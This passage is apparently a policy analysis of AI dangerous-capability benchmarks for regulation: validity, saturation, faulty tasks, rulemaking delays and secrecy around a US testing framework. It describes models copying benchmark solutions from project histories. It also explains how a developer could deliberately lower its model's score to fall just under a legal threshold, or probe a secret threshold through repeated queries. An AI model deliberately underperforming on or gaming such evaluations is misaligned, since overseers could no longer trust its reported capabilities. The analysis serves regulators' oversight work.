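The most important criterion is validity, which means that more dangerous models should score higher. According to *SciHazard*, earlier tests of scientific hazards mostly check whether a model can recall facts, and rarely whether it can help with realistic misuse. A model that can name the ingredients of a poison may be no more dangerous than an encyclopaedia. One way to check validity is to run the benchmark on several models that experts have already studied closely, for example through red-teaming, and see whether it ranks them as the experts do.

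Coverage is a property of the whole suite. Five excellent benchmarks on finding flaws would leave most of the hospital attack untested.

Reliability concerns how much the score would change if the Administrator tested the same model again. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in February 2026 NIST distinguished accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a model gets 300 of the invented 500 right, its accuracy on those 500 is 60%. But the Administrator cares about all the flaws of that kind, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 500. NIST says the two kinds of accuracy need different calculations, and that evaluators often mix them up.

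A test also needs room above current scores, or it can't separate the best models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many of the tasks no longer provided any information about current models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers also think are the ones relevant to real-world risks. An average over the whole benchmark can hide these gains. For example, if a model gets all 400 easy questions right on a 500-question benchmark and doubles its score on the 100 hard ones from 30 to 60, its overall score rises only from 86% to 92%.

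The last criterion is cost, which conflicts with validity. A realistic break-in test might take a model hours of computing per attempt, while a multiple-choice question takes seconds. Cheap tests are fine for ruling out models that are obviously too weak to be dangerous. When a model might be dangerous, saving a few thousand dollars on testing seems hard to justify for a product that cost hundreds of millions to develop.

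### One score from many benchmarks

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published two outside studies in 2025 on how benchmarks could help classify models under the AI Act. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), covers general capability. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this definition is relative, the Commission needs a way to rank models.

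The method is principal components analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique for reducing many measurements to a few. Here is an invented example with three models and two tests.

| Model | Test A | Test B | A, standardised | B, standardised | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | −1 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 0 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Z | 80% | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average (60 and 30) and dividing by its standard deviation (20 and 10). PCA then finds the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as far as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. When scores on two tests tend to rise together, both weights are about 0.71. The combined score, called the first principal component, captures 75% of the variation in the table. The other 25% is the difference between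 X and Y, which tie on the combined score although Y is better at test A and X is better at test B. If test B were about toxic chemicals, a regulator would want to know that X is better at it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a basket of six public benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro has exam questions with ten answer options.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
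- MATH level 5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test.
- HumanEval asks for short programs.
- SWE-bench Verified tests work on real software, and they would use 50 of its 500 tasks to save money.
- MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering, and they would use its "lite" version.

Hobbhahn and colleagues chose their basket of benchmarks using rules of thumb. A benchmark should be widely accepted, for example with more than 100 citations, and should test skills that the rest of the basket doesn't. The three best models shouldn't all be within one percentage point of the maximum score. Running it should take no more than about $1,000, or three days of one skilled person's time. It should also be public if developers are to test their own models, though the authority could add hidden questions. They admit that indicators like citations are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick, and would give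 the authority the final say, perhaps with advice from an expert group. Citations are a particularly poor guide for dangerous capabilities, since the most cited tests are the ones developers have had the most time to practise on.

For a demonstration, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks and got a formula that multiplies each score, written as a fraction, by a weight. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it works like this:

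| Benchmark | GPT-4o's score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |

The last column adds up to 6.23. Subtracting a constant of 5.25 gives a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. That score can serve as a cut-off, so that any model scoring at least 0.99 counts as having high impact capabilities, but it has no meaning by itself.

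Once the tests are on a common scale, the formula gives them almost equal weight (between 23% and 26% each), so an ordinary average would rank the models in much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version along these lines and would recommend it to an authority that wants a method the public can follow. That seems the better choice, because a company that disputes its classification could check the calculation by hand.

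The choice of reference model matters far more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the cut-off, but only two do with OpenAI's o1-preview. PCA can rank the models, but it can't determine how far down the ranking the danger begins. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authority and call GPT-4o an arbitrary example. By July 2025 they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

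They also tested whether the ranking was stable. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and dropping any one benchmark reversed the order of at most 23 pairs. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every score reversed nine. They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. But a regulator cares most about the models near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and missed the cut-off by 0.05, which is equivalent to about 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond. With the weights held fixed, errors of the size they tested would have put it over the cut-off about one time in three.

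A worse problem is that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from last in their table with −2.66, well below the small and much older Llama 2 7B. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, came fifth from the top. R1 scored low because it kept running out of its text allowance before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues flag the result as broken and say a real implementation would have to be much more rigorous.

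This matters for another part of their proposal, testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Models that reach that score would take GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%, and only those that passed would take the expensive tests. This saves money on weak models. But R1 got 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so it would have skipped the later tests, which might have exposed the mistake. A regulator who tests in stages should have someone read a sample of the answers before exempting a model from further tests.

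The basket is also a weak measure of any particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests wouldn't help to assess biological capabilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The basket suits the EU's question about which models are at the frontier, but it would be a poor way to find out which ones could help the hospital gang.

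### Tests of harmful behaviour

The second study, by Vanschoren alone, addresses that gap. A model can be well behind the frontier in general and still be good at one dangerous task, or unusually likely to help someone with it. Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual trigger", under which the Commission would consider both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful outputs and behaviour.

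Regulators have many safety benchmarks to choose from. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a very narrow subject, and many use questions written by language models, which can make them unreliable. Quality also varies by risk. He calls cybersecurity quite a mature field, with an established set of tests from Meta. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, he found several efforts under way. Tests of harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage.

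His examples show how early this work is. One manipulation test, OpenAI's MakeMePay, has an AI try to talk another AI into handing over money, and the result may not predict how well it would manipulate a pensioner. For loss of control, he cites the time horizon used by the research group METR, which is the length of task a model can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. This measures the model's autonomy, which doesn't necessarily indicate how hard the model would be to switch off.

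He also found that static safety tests were already revealing problems. On AILuminate, many models gave a bad response to more than 10% of the prompts. But a result like this reflects both what a model can do and what it refuses to do. A developer can improve it by training the model to refuse more often, which leaves the underlying ability available to anyone who gets around the refusals. So an Administrator deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability can't rely on a good safety score. The score is more useful for judging whether the safeguards work.

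Vanschoren recommends shared infrastructure to lower costs and public incentives for better tests. He worked from the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, but the four risks he covers are still a sensible list for a test suite to address.

### Do popular benchmarks cover the EU's risks?

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, tried to measure the gap between the code and the tests that developers report. They took 13 capabilities and 9 "propensities" (behavioural tendencies) from the code and counted how many benchmark questions tested each one. They picked five benchmarks that appeared in public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 115,700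 of them from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Category in the EU code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
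| Automated AI research | 0 |

They also found no questions on two of the propensities, collusion and conflict with other AI systems. They conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the code requires.

Prandi and colleagues had 194,955 questions to label, too many to do by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first compared three models with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, and Gemini did best. Its agreement with the experts was fairly good for such a messy task, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

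But the check is weakest for the categories that matter most. If Gemini's count of 31 cyber questions is about right, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 cyber questions on average, so the experts had little chance to test whether Gemini can recognise one. Prandi and colleagues reply that the gaps are so large that a reasonable error rate wouldn't change the findings. They are probably right for these six benchmarks, since school and university exams rarely test skills such as self-replication.

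Some of the other labels look dubious. Gemini marked 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination. Three quarters of a very hard exam seems unlikely to be about harmful intentions, and the matching figures suggest that Gemini attached both labels more or less automatically. The hallucination total is also inflated, because Gemini counted ordinary factual questions on the grounds that a wrong answer is a falsehood. Prandi and colleagues admit that this confuses making things up with not knowing. Their tables also give different figures for the total, 104,640 in one and 106,680 in another.

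The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem than the labels. Prandi and colleagues left out tests of coding and mathematics because they saw little direct connection with safety, although coding ability is highly relevant to cyberattacks and AI research. Their own review of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, but they didn't include it in their six benchmarks, so they were bound to find few questions about biological weapons. They say they wanted to study the public evidence that developers commonly cite, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests that are often confidential.

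*Bench-2-CoP* gives a regulator a good reason to reject an MMLU score as evidence about cyberattacks or loss of control. It doesn't establish that no suitable tests exist, and Vanschoren found plenty for cyber in the same year. A regulator should also be careful with the percentages, such as the 0.8% "coverage" of cyber offence, because they give a category's share of all the questions. Deleting 100,000 trivia questions would roughly double that figure, even though the number of cyber questions would stay the same.

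### DualChem, a test made to order

When no existing test is suitable, a government can commission one. CAISSI did this with Scale AI, which may have a conflict of interest because it builds tests for both governments and AI developers. The partnership began in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, took about 20 months to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported it on 28 October 2026.

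Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning an honest chemist and a poisoner could both have reasons to ask them. According to Scale, earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Dual-use questions make the test more valid, because someone who wants to make a chemical weapon is unlikely to say so in the prompt. Scale also kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn them.

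Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%, which leaves plenty of room for future models to score higher. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These figures are Scale's own, and outsiders can't easily check them while the questions are secret.

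DualChem measures whether a model gets the chemistry right, whether it identifies the danger and whether it answers at all. An Administrator should keep these results separate, since a low accuracy figure could come from refusals or from chemistry errors.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team also wanted to study how much "uplift" a novice could get. That would take a human uplift trial, because a novice also has to notice wrong answers, obtain the ingredients and do the work in a real lab. The figures FedScoop reports don't include a score for human chemists or novices, so it is hard to say whether 67% is alarming. Correct answers to dual-use questions are also, by design, useful to honest chemists, so a high score might only mean that the model is a good chemistry assistant.

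DualChem has no official threshold either. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could build similar tests in any other field the government cares about. For each field, someone would still have to find out how the scores relate to the danger, which would be harder than writing the questions.

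CAISSI has started drafting guidance for that kind of work. On 24 November 2026 it published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first public draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to a recent executive order.

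An uplift study could provide the evidence of validity that DualChem lacks. CAISSI could give one group of novices a model that did badly on the 600 questions, a second group a model that did well, and a third group only the internet. All three groups would attempt the same harmless synthesis in a supervised lab. If the novices with the higher-scoring model did much better, a DualChem score would be some evidence of how dangerous a model is. If all three groups did equally badly, it would be hard to justify a legal threshold based on the score.

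## How long does a chosen benchmark stay useful?

A benchmark can stop being useful because models get so good at it that it no longer separates the best ones (researchers call this saturation), or because someone discovers that many of its questions or answers are wrong. Several well-known benchmarks have recently lasted less than two years, and a binding regulation can take longer than that to write.

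### Saturation

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The hardest would take a specialist several days. The best score was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

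Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026, so later scores aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see some of its problems. In September, its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had scored 97.6%, which works out to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Within days the same model had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated after 14 months.

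Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of how this happens. They give each question a power to tell leading models apart:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how much the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so a question is most informative when the best models can only just answer it. A benchmark's validity, B, is a weighted sum of its questions' powers. The variance of a score's random error is proportional to 1/B², so halving the validity quadruples the variance.

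The model also shows why a regulator can't simply pick the hardest available test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero. The benchmark leaves plenty of room to measure future models, but for now it can't show which of the four models that scored zero is best at mathematics.

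A saturated test can still support a fixed threshold. If 60% on the cyber test marks the point of danger, a model with 99% belongs in the regulated group and one with 40% doesn't, however well the leaders do. But officials can no longer see how far past the threshold a model is. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws of the previous three months, partly because it worried that the models had already seen the older ones. On this version, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest that the older test hid a large difference between the two models.

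### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, gives a model a real bug report and runs hidden tests on its fix. To make the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the tasks still had serious faults.

The audit, published in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they flagged. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the hidden tests only accepted repairs written in a particular way. One, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from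 the description.

The 59.4% applies to 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, although people sometimes quote it as if it applied to all of them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the total, though the other 362 may have faults of their own. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered details of the real software release.

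OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July after another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their work judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken (34.1%). The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even on the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. Overly lax tests partly explain this. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, which is why the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular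 AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI has an interest in the result, since a broken test excuses its models' failures. But it was criticising its own benchmark in February and its own advice in July, and an independent audit of the whole of SWE-bench Pro supports its conclusion. The audit, described on LessWrong in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, which would be serious if a law depended on the test.

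Problems written by experts contain errors too. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These included 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. Mathematicians had written and vetted all 50, and Tier 4 had been in use for almost a year.

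In a legal test, faults like these can move the threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose a model is regulated if it scores 300 points (60%) on the 500 cyber questions, but 150 of them have wrong answers, so correct solutions to those earn nothing. The model then has to earn its 300 points on the 350 sound questions, which raises the real threshold to 86% of them. A model that solves 250 of the 350 scores 50% and is not regulated. When the Administrator removes the bad questions, the same model scores 71% and is regulated.

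OpenAI notes that better models make such faults easier to find. This helps future tests, but it also means a regulator that chooses a benchmark should expect someone to find embarrassing mistakes in it soon afterwards.

### How long the law takes

A US agency that wants to put a benchmark into a binding rule normally has to go through federal rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a final rule usually can't take effect until at least 30 days after it is published. Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order on White House review of regulations, recommends at least 60 days for comments in most cases and allows the White House up to 90 days to review a significant rule. Drafting the rule and answering the comments take more time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average,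 ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

The European Commission can move faster. It normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of feedback and consults experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object under Article 97 of the AI Act, and either can extend this by another three.

US agencies can issue guidance even faster, because it doesn't require the full rulemaking procedure. CAISI is allowing 90 days for comments on its draft guidance about uplift studies. Unlike a rule, though, guidance doesn't bind developers.

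An agency can also write an outside standard into a rule by citing a dated edition, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Federal regulations limit this to the edition the Office of the Federal Register approved, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. That would be awkward for a benchmark that is revised after release, such as FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the models' token budget (the amount of text they could read and write) tenfold in November 2025 and repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. A rule citing the original edition would still require the smaller budget and all 19 faulty problems.

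If an agency proposes a benchmark in early January, when the best model scores 5%, and scores then rise as fast as they did on Tier 4, the benchmark will be saturated by March of the following year. The table uses the periods above and fairly optimistic guesses about how quickly officials can revise a draft.

| Route | Steps after the January proposal | In force | Time before saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
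| US guidance | 90 days of comments, one month of revision | May | 10 months |
| EU delegated act | Four weeks of feedback, two months of revision, three months for objections | July | 8 months |
| EU delegated act, extended | The same, with six months for objections | October | 5 months |
| US binding rule | 60 days of comments, four months of revision, 90 days of White House review, 30 days' notice | November | 4 months |

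A US rule that took four years would come into force 34 months after the benchmark saturated. Other benchmarks may last longer than Tier 4. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, an older language test on which models passed the human level within 18 months.

Someone could also find a fault in the test before the agency finishes the rule. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months, and five months after the January proposal the agency would still be revising its draft. If a fault were found, the agency would have to replace the faulty questions, and a court could require another round of comments if the final test differed too much from the proposed one.

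Executive Order 14409 avoids these delays because the NSA director can change the classified threshold without rulemaking. But a developer may not find out that the threshold has changed.

### Ways to keep up

The simplest solution is to name the dangerous capability in the statute and the tests in guidance. The statute could refer to "the ability to break into a hospital network without expert help", and officials could replace the benchmark whenever they had a better one. However, a developer can't tell from such a statute whether its model is covered, and it can argue in a dispute that the official test doesn't measure the capability in the statute. An agency that treats its guidance as binding may also lose in court for skipping the rulemaking procedure. This approach still seems better than naming a benchmark in the statute, where only the legislature can remove it.

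Fixed review dates reduce developers' certainty much less, because everyone knows when the rules may change. But a yearly review, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, may be too slow, since a test can gain and lose favor within a year, as SWE-bench Pro did. The law could also require a review whenever the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum (the sign of saturation that Hobbhahn and colleagues use), or when an audit finds faults in, say, 10% of the questions. The old test should stay in force during the review, so that a delay doesn't leave the law without a test, unless faults in the test prompted the review.

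A threshold tied to the best existing model would rise without any amendment to the law. Suppose a law covers every model that scores at least 90% of the leader's score on ExploitBench. While GPT-5.6 Sol led with 78.5%, the threshold would have been about 71%. When Astra scored 100%, the threshold would have risen to 90% and the law would have stopped covering Sol, even though Sol's ability to attack computers hadn't changed. A developer couldn't calculate its duties in advance, because they would depend on what its competitors released.

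A relative threshold suits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative. For dangerous capabilities an absolute threshold is better, because the existence of Astra doesn't make Sol any less dangerous to a hospital. An absolute threshold also gives developers more certainty, at least until the test changes.

The test will have to change, so the regulator needs replacements ready, and these are slow to make. DualChem took about 20 months, longer than Tier 4 lasted, so work on the next test may have to begin before the current one is in use. Replacements may also get more expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that questions hard enough to separate the best models require scarce experts, and that the cost per question will rise faster and faster as models improve, though they assume this steep rise rather than prove it. They also argue that private companies will spend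 too little on good tests because most of the benefit goes to others, which is a decent argument for public funding.

A replacement also needs its own threshold. The fairest method is to run both tests on the same models and find the new score that matches the old threshold. If models that score about 60% on the old test score about 25% on the new one, 25% becomes the threshold, and developers keep some certainty about what the law covers. This doesn't work if the new test is much harder. Sol scored 78.5% on the original ExploitBench and only 5.5% on the version with recent flaws, so a model that scored 60% on the original would probably score close to zero on the newer version, as would many weaker and less dangerous models. The regulator would do better to introduce the new test while the old one can still separate the leading models, and to include some questions of medium difficulty.

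## What should be published, and what kept secret?

Each time an Administrator adopts a new test, it has to decide which details to publish. These could include the capabilities tested, the method, sample tasks, the threshold, the scores, and the full task set. Some of these would help someone who wants to cheat or cause harm much more than others.

### What each part gives away

Announcing which capabilities a test measures carries almost no risk. If the Administrator says that the hypothetical 500-question test checks whether a model can find and trigger software flaws, developers know what to look for in their own laboratories. Researchers can point out that the test doesn't check whether a model can move through a network unnoticed, and the public can see that it doesn't cover biological weapons. Criminals learn little, because they already know that governments worry about hacking. A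 very specific list is riskier. If it named one make of valve controller used in water plants, attackers would learn where the state thinks its defences are weak.

The method includes the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the harness and the elicitation. A score means little to someone who doesn't know the method, since the number of attempts alone can move a model across the threshold. If the method is published, a statistician can spot a bad rule without seeing the questions, and a developer can apply the method to its own questions to find out early whether its model may be regulated. But a developer that knows the exact prompts and tools could train its model to recognise the official test and behave differently there. Publishing the method in general terms and keeping the exact prompts private avoids most of this problem.

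Sample tasks let outsiders judge the quality of the questions. Suppose 15% of the 500 have wrong answers, slightly less than the share of faulty tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. If the Administrator publishes 20 questions picked at random, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that critics will have at least one faulty question to find. If officials pick their 20 best questions instead, outsiders learn very little about the rest. Published questions can no longer count towards the score, so publishing 20 shrinks the test by 4%. In chemistry even one real question might be dangerous to publish, so the samples would have to be harmless questions of the same type.

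Publishing the threshold lets honest companies plan their releases and lets citizens argue about whether 60% is too lax, but it also lets a dishonest company work out how far to lower its score. If its model would get 310 of 500 questions right (62%), it only needs to lose 11 of them to fall below the threshold. Chance alone could easily move the score by that much on a different 500 questions, so nobody would notice. If the threshold is secret, the company has to guess how far to drop, and a model that falls to 30% would look suspicious. The company can only aim this precisely if it can estimate its own score, which is difficult when the questions are private, so publishing the threshold is much safer with private questions than with public ones.

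Published scores help buyers choose a model and let researchers check whether the scores predict real attacks. Criminals can also use them to decide which model to rent. Every result also reveals a little about the test. Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. If a developer could produce versions with known scores on the classified test, it could find the secret threshold to within one percentage point from seven yes-or-no answers, because each answer halves the range and 2⁷ is 128. No developer knows its classified scores that well, but even with a rough guess at them, it could learn something about the threshold from the answers.

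Publishing the full task set lets outsiders check every task for mistakes, but it also lets developers train their models for the test. How much publication helps attackers depends on the subject. Publishing 500 toy programs is harmless, but publishing 500 unrepaired flaws in real hospital software would help criminals attack hospitals. That danger mostly disappears once the hospitals have installed the repairs. A recipe for a nerve agent stays dangerous, so some chemistry questions should probably never be published.

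### The withheld American framework

The US government has said publicly that its classified benchmarking measures cyber capabilities, but it has disclosed very little else about the benchmarking. It has also withheld the framework document that sets out how the voluntary scheme works.

The White House declared the framework final on 3 August 2026. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it. The White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). A few details emerged after officials met leading technology companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett,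 2026) reported that the plan would exempt lower-cost models that developers let others download and run themselves.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework, Gold reported in September (*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say who had taken part.

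By then the dispute was in court. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against the concentration of power, had requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department. It filed its *Complaint* (2026) in the federal district court in Washington, along with *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which requested a quick order against the agencies. The group wanted all the unclassified material by 30 September, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*.

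On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (a government clearinghouse for software flaws), documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for both schemes. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reply and its index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

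| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; executive privilege |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Executive privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners officials had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

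The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it can't contain an extensive test. The earliest listed messages about partners are from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were deciding who could have early access before they had finished writing down how the scheme worked. The government cited a draft order for the legal authority, which is an odd source for it, and listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

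The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the administration's earlier statements. FOIA's national security exemption covers only records that officials have properly classified. In early September, TecnoAndroid described the benchmarking as classified but the framework as unclassified, and reported a spokesperson as saying that unclassified material won't necessarily be released to everyone. Perhaps the report was wrong, or officials classified the framework afterwards. The 2009 executive order on classified information allows officials to classify a record even after someone has requested it under FOIA, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement.

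The other grounds have weaknesses too. The 2015 law protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, which seems a poor fit for a policy that officials wrote. Executive privilege is stronger for advice to the President than for a finished policy. In 2013 a judge on the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it well beyond the President's advisers. If the framework really is classified, though, that ruling won't help Protect Democracy much, because courts usually defer to the executive on national security.

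Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and the government doesn't seem to have released the framework since. The judge can read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers. The government says no part can be released separately, which would be surprising if the pages include, for example, the definition of a covered model or the procedure for submitting one.

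The signatories of a separate White House accord with AI companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones the article reports would require a company or the government to publish test results.

### The halt in CAISSI's reports

The government has also restricted what its civilian testers publish. In June 2026, about a week after the President signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies implemented the order. The story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.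 The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a move by Cairncross and his allies to get more control over testing, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work the centre was already doing.

The halt apparently outlasted the 60 days the order allowed for building the benchmarking process. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that in August Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the AP story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre also had no permanent leader. Critics worried that the White House might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that closeness to the President might bring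 it more money and influence.

The centre has not stopped publishing entirely. NIST launched its programme of held-out tests in the summer, after the June instruction. Scale AI published DualChem, the chemistry benchmark it built with the centre, in late October. On 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press story, the centre published its draft guidance on uplift studies. All three are consistent with the original report if the halt applies only to the centre's own assessments of particular models. The centre can apparently still publish testing methods.

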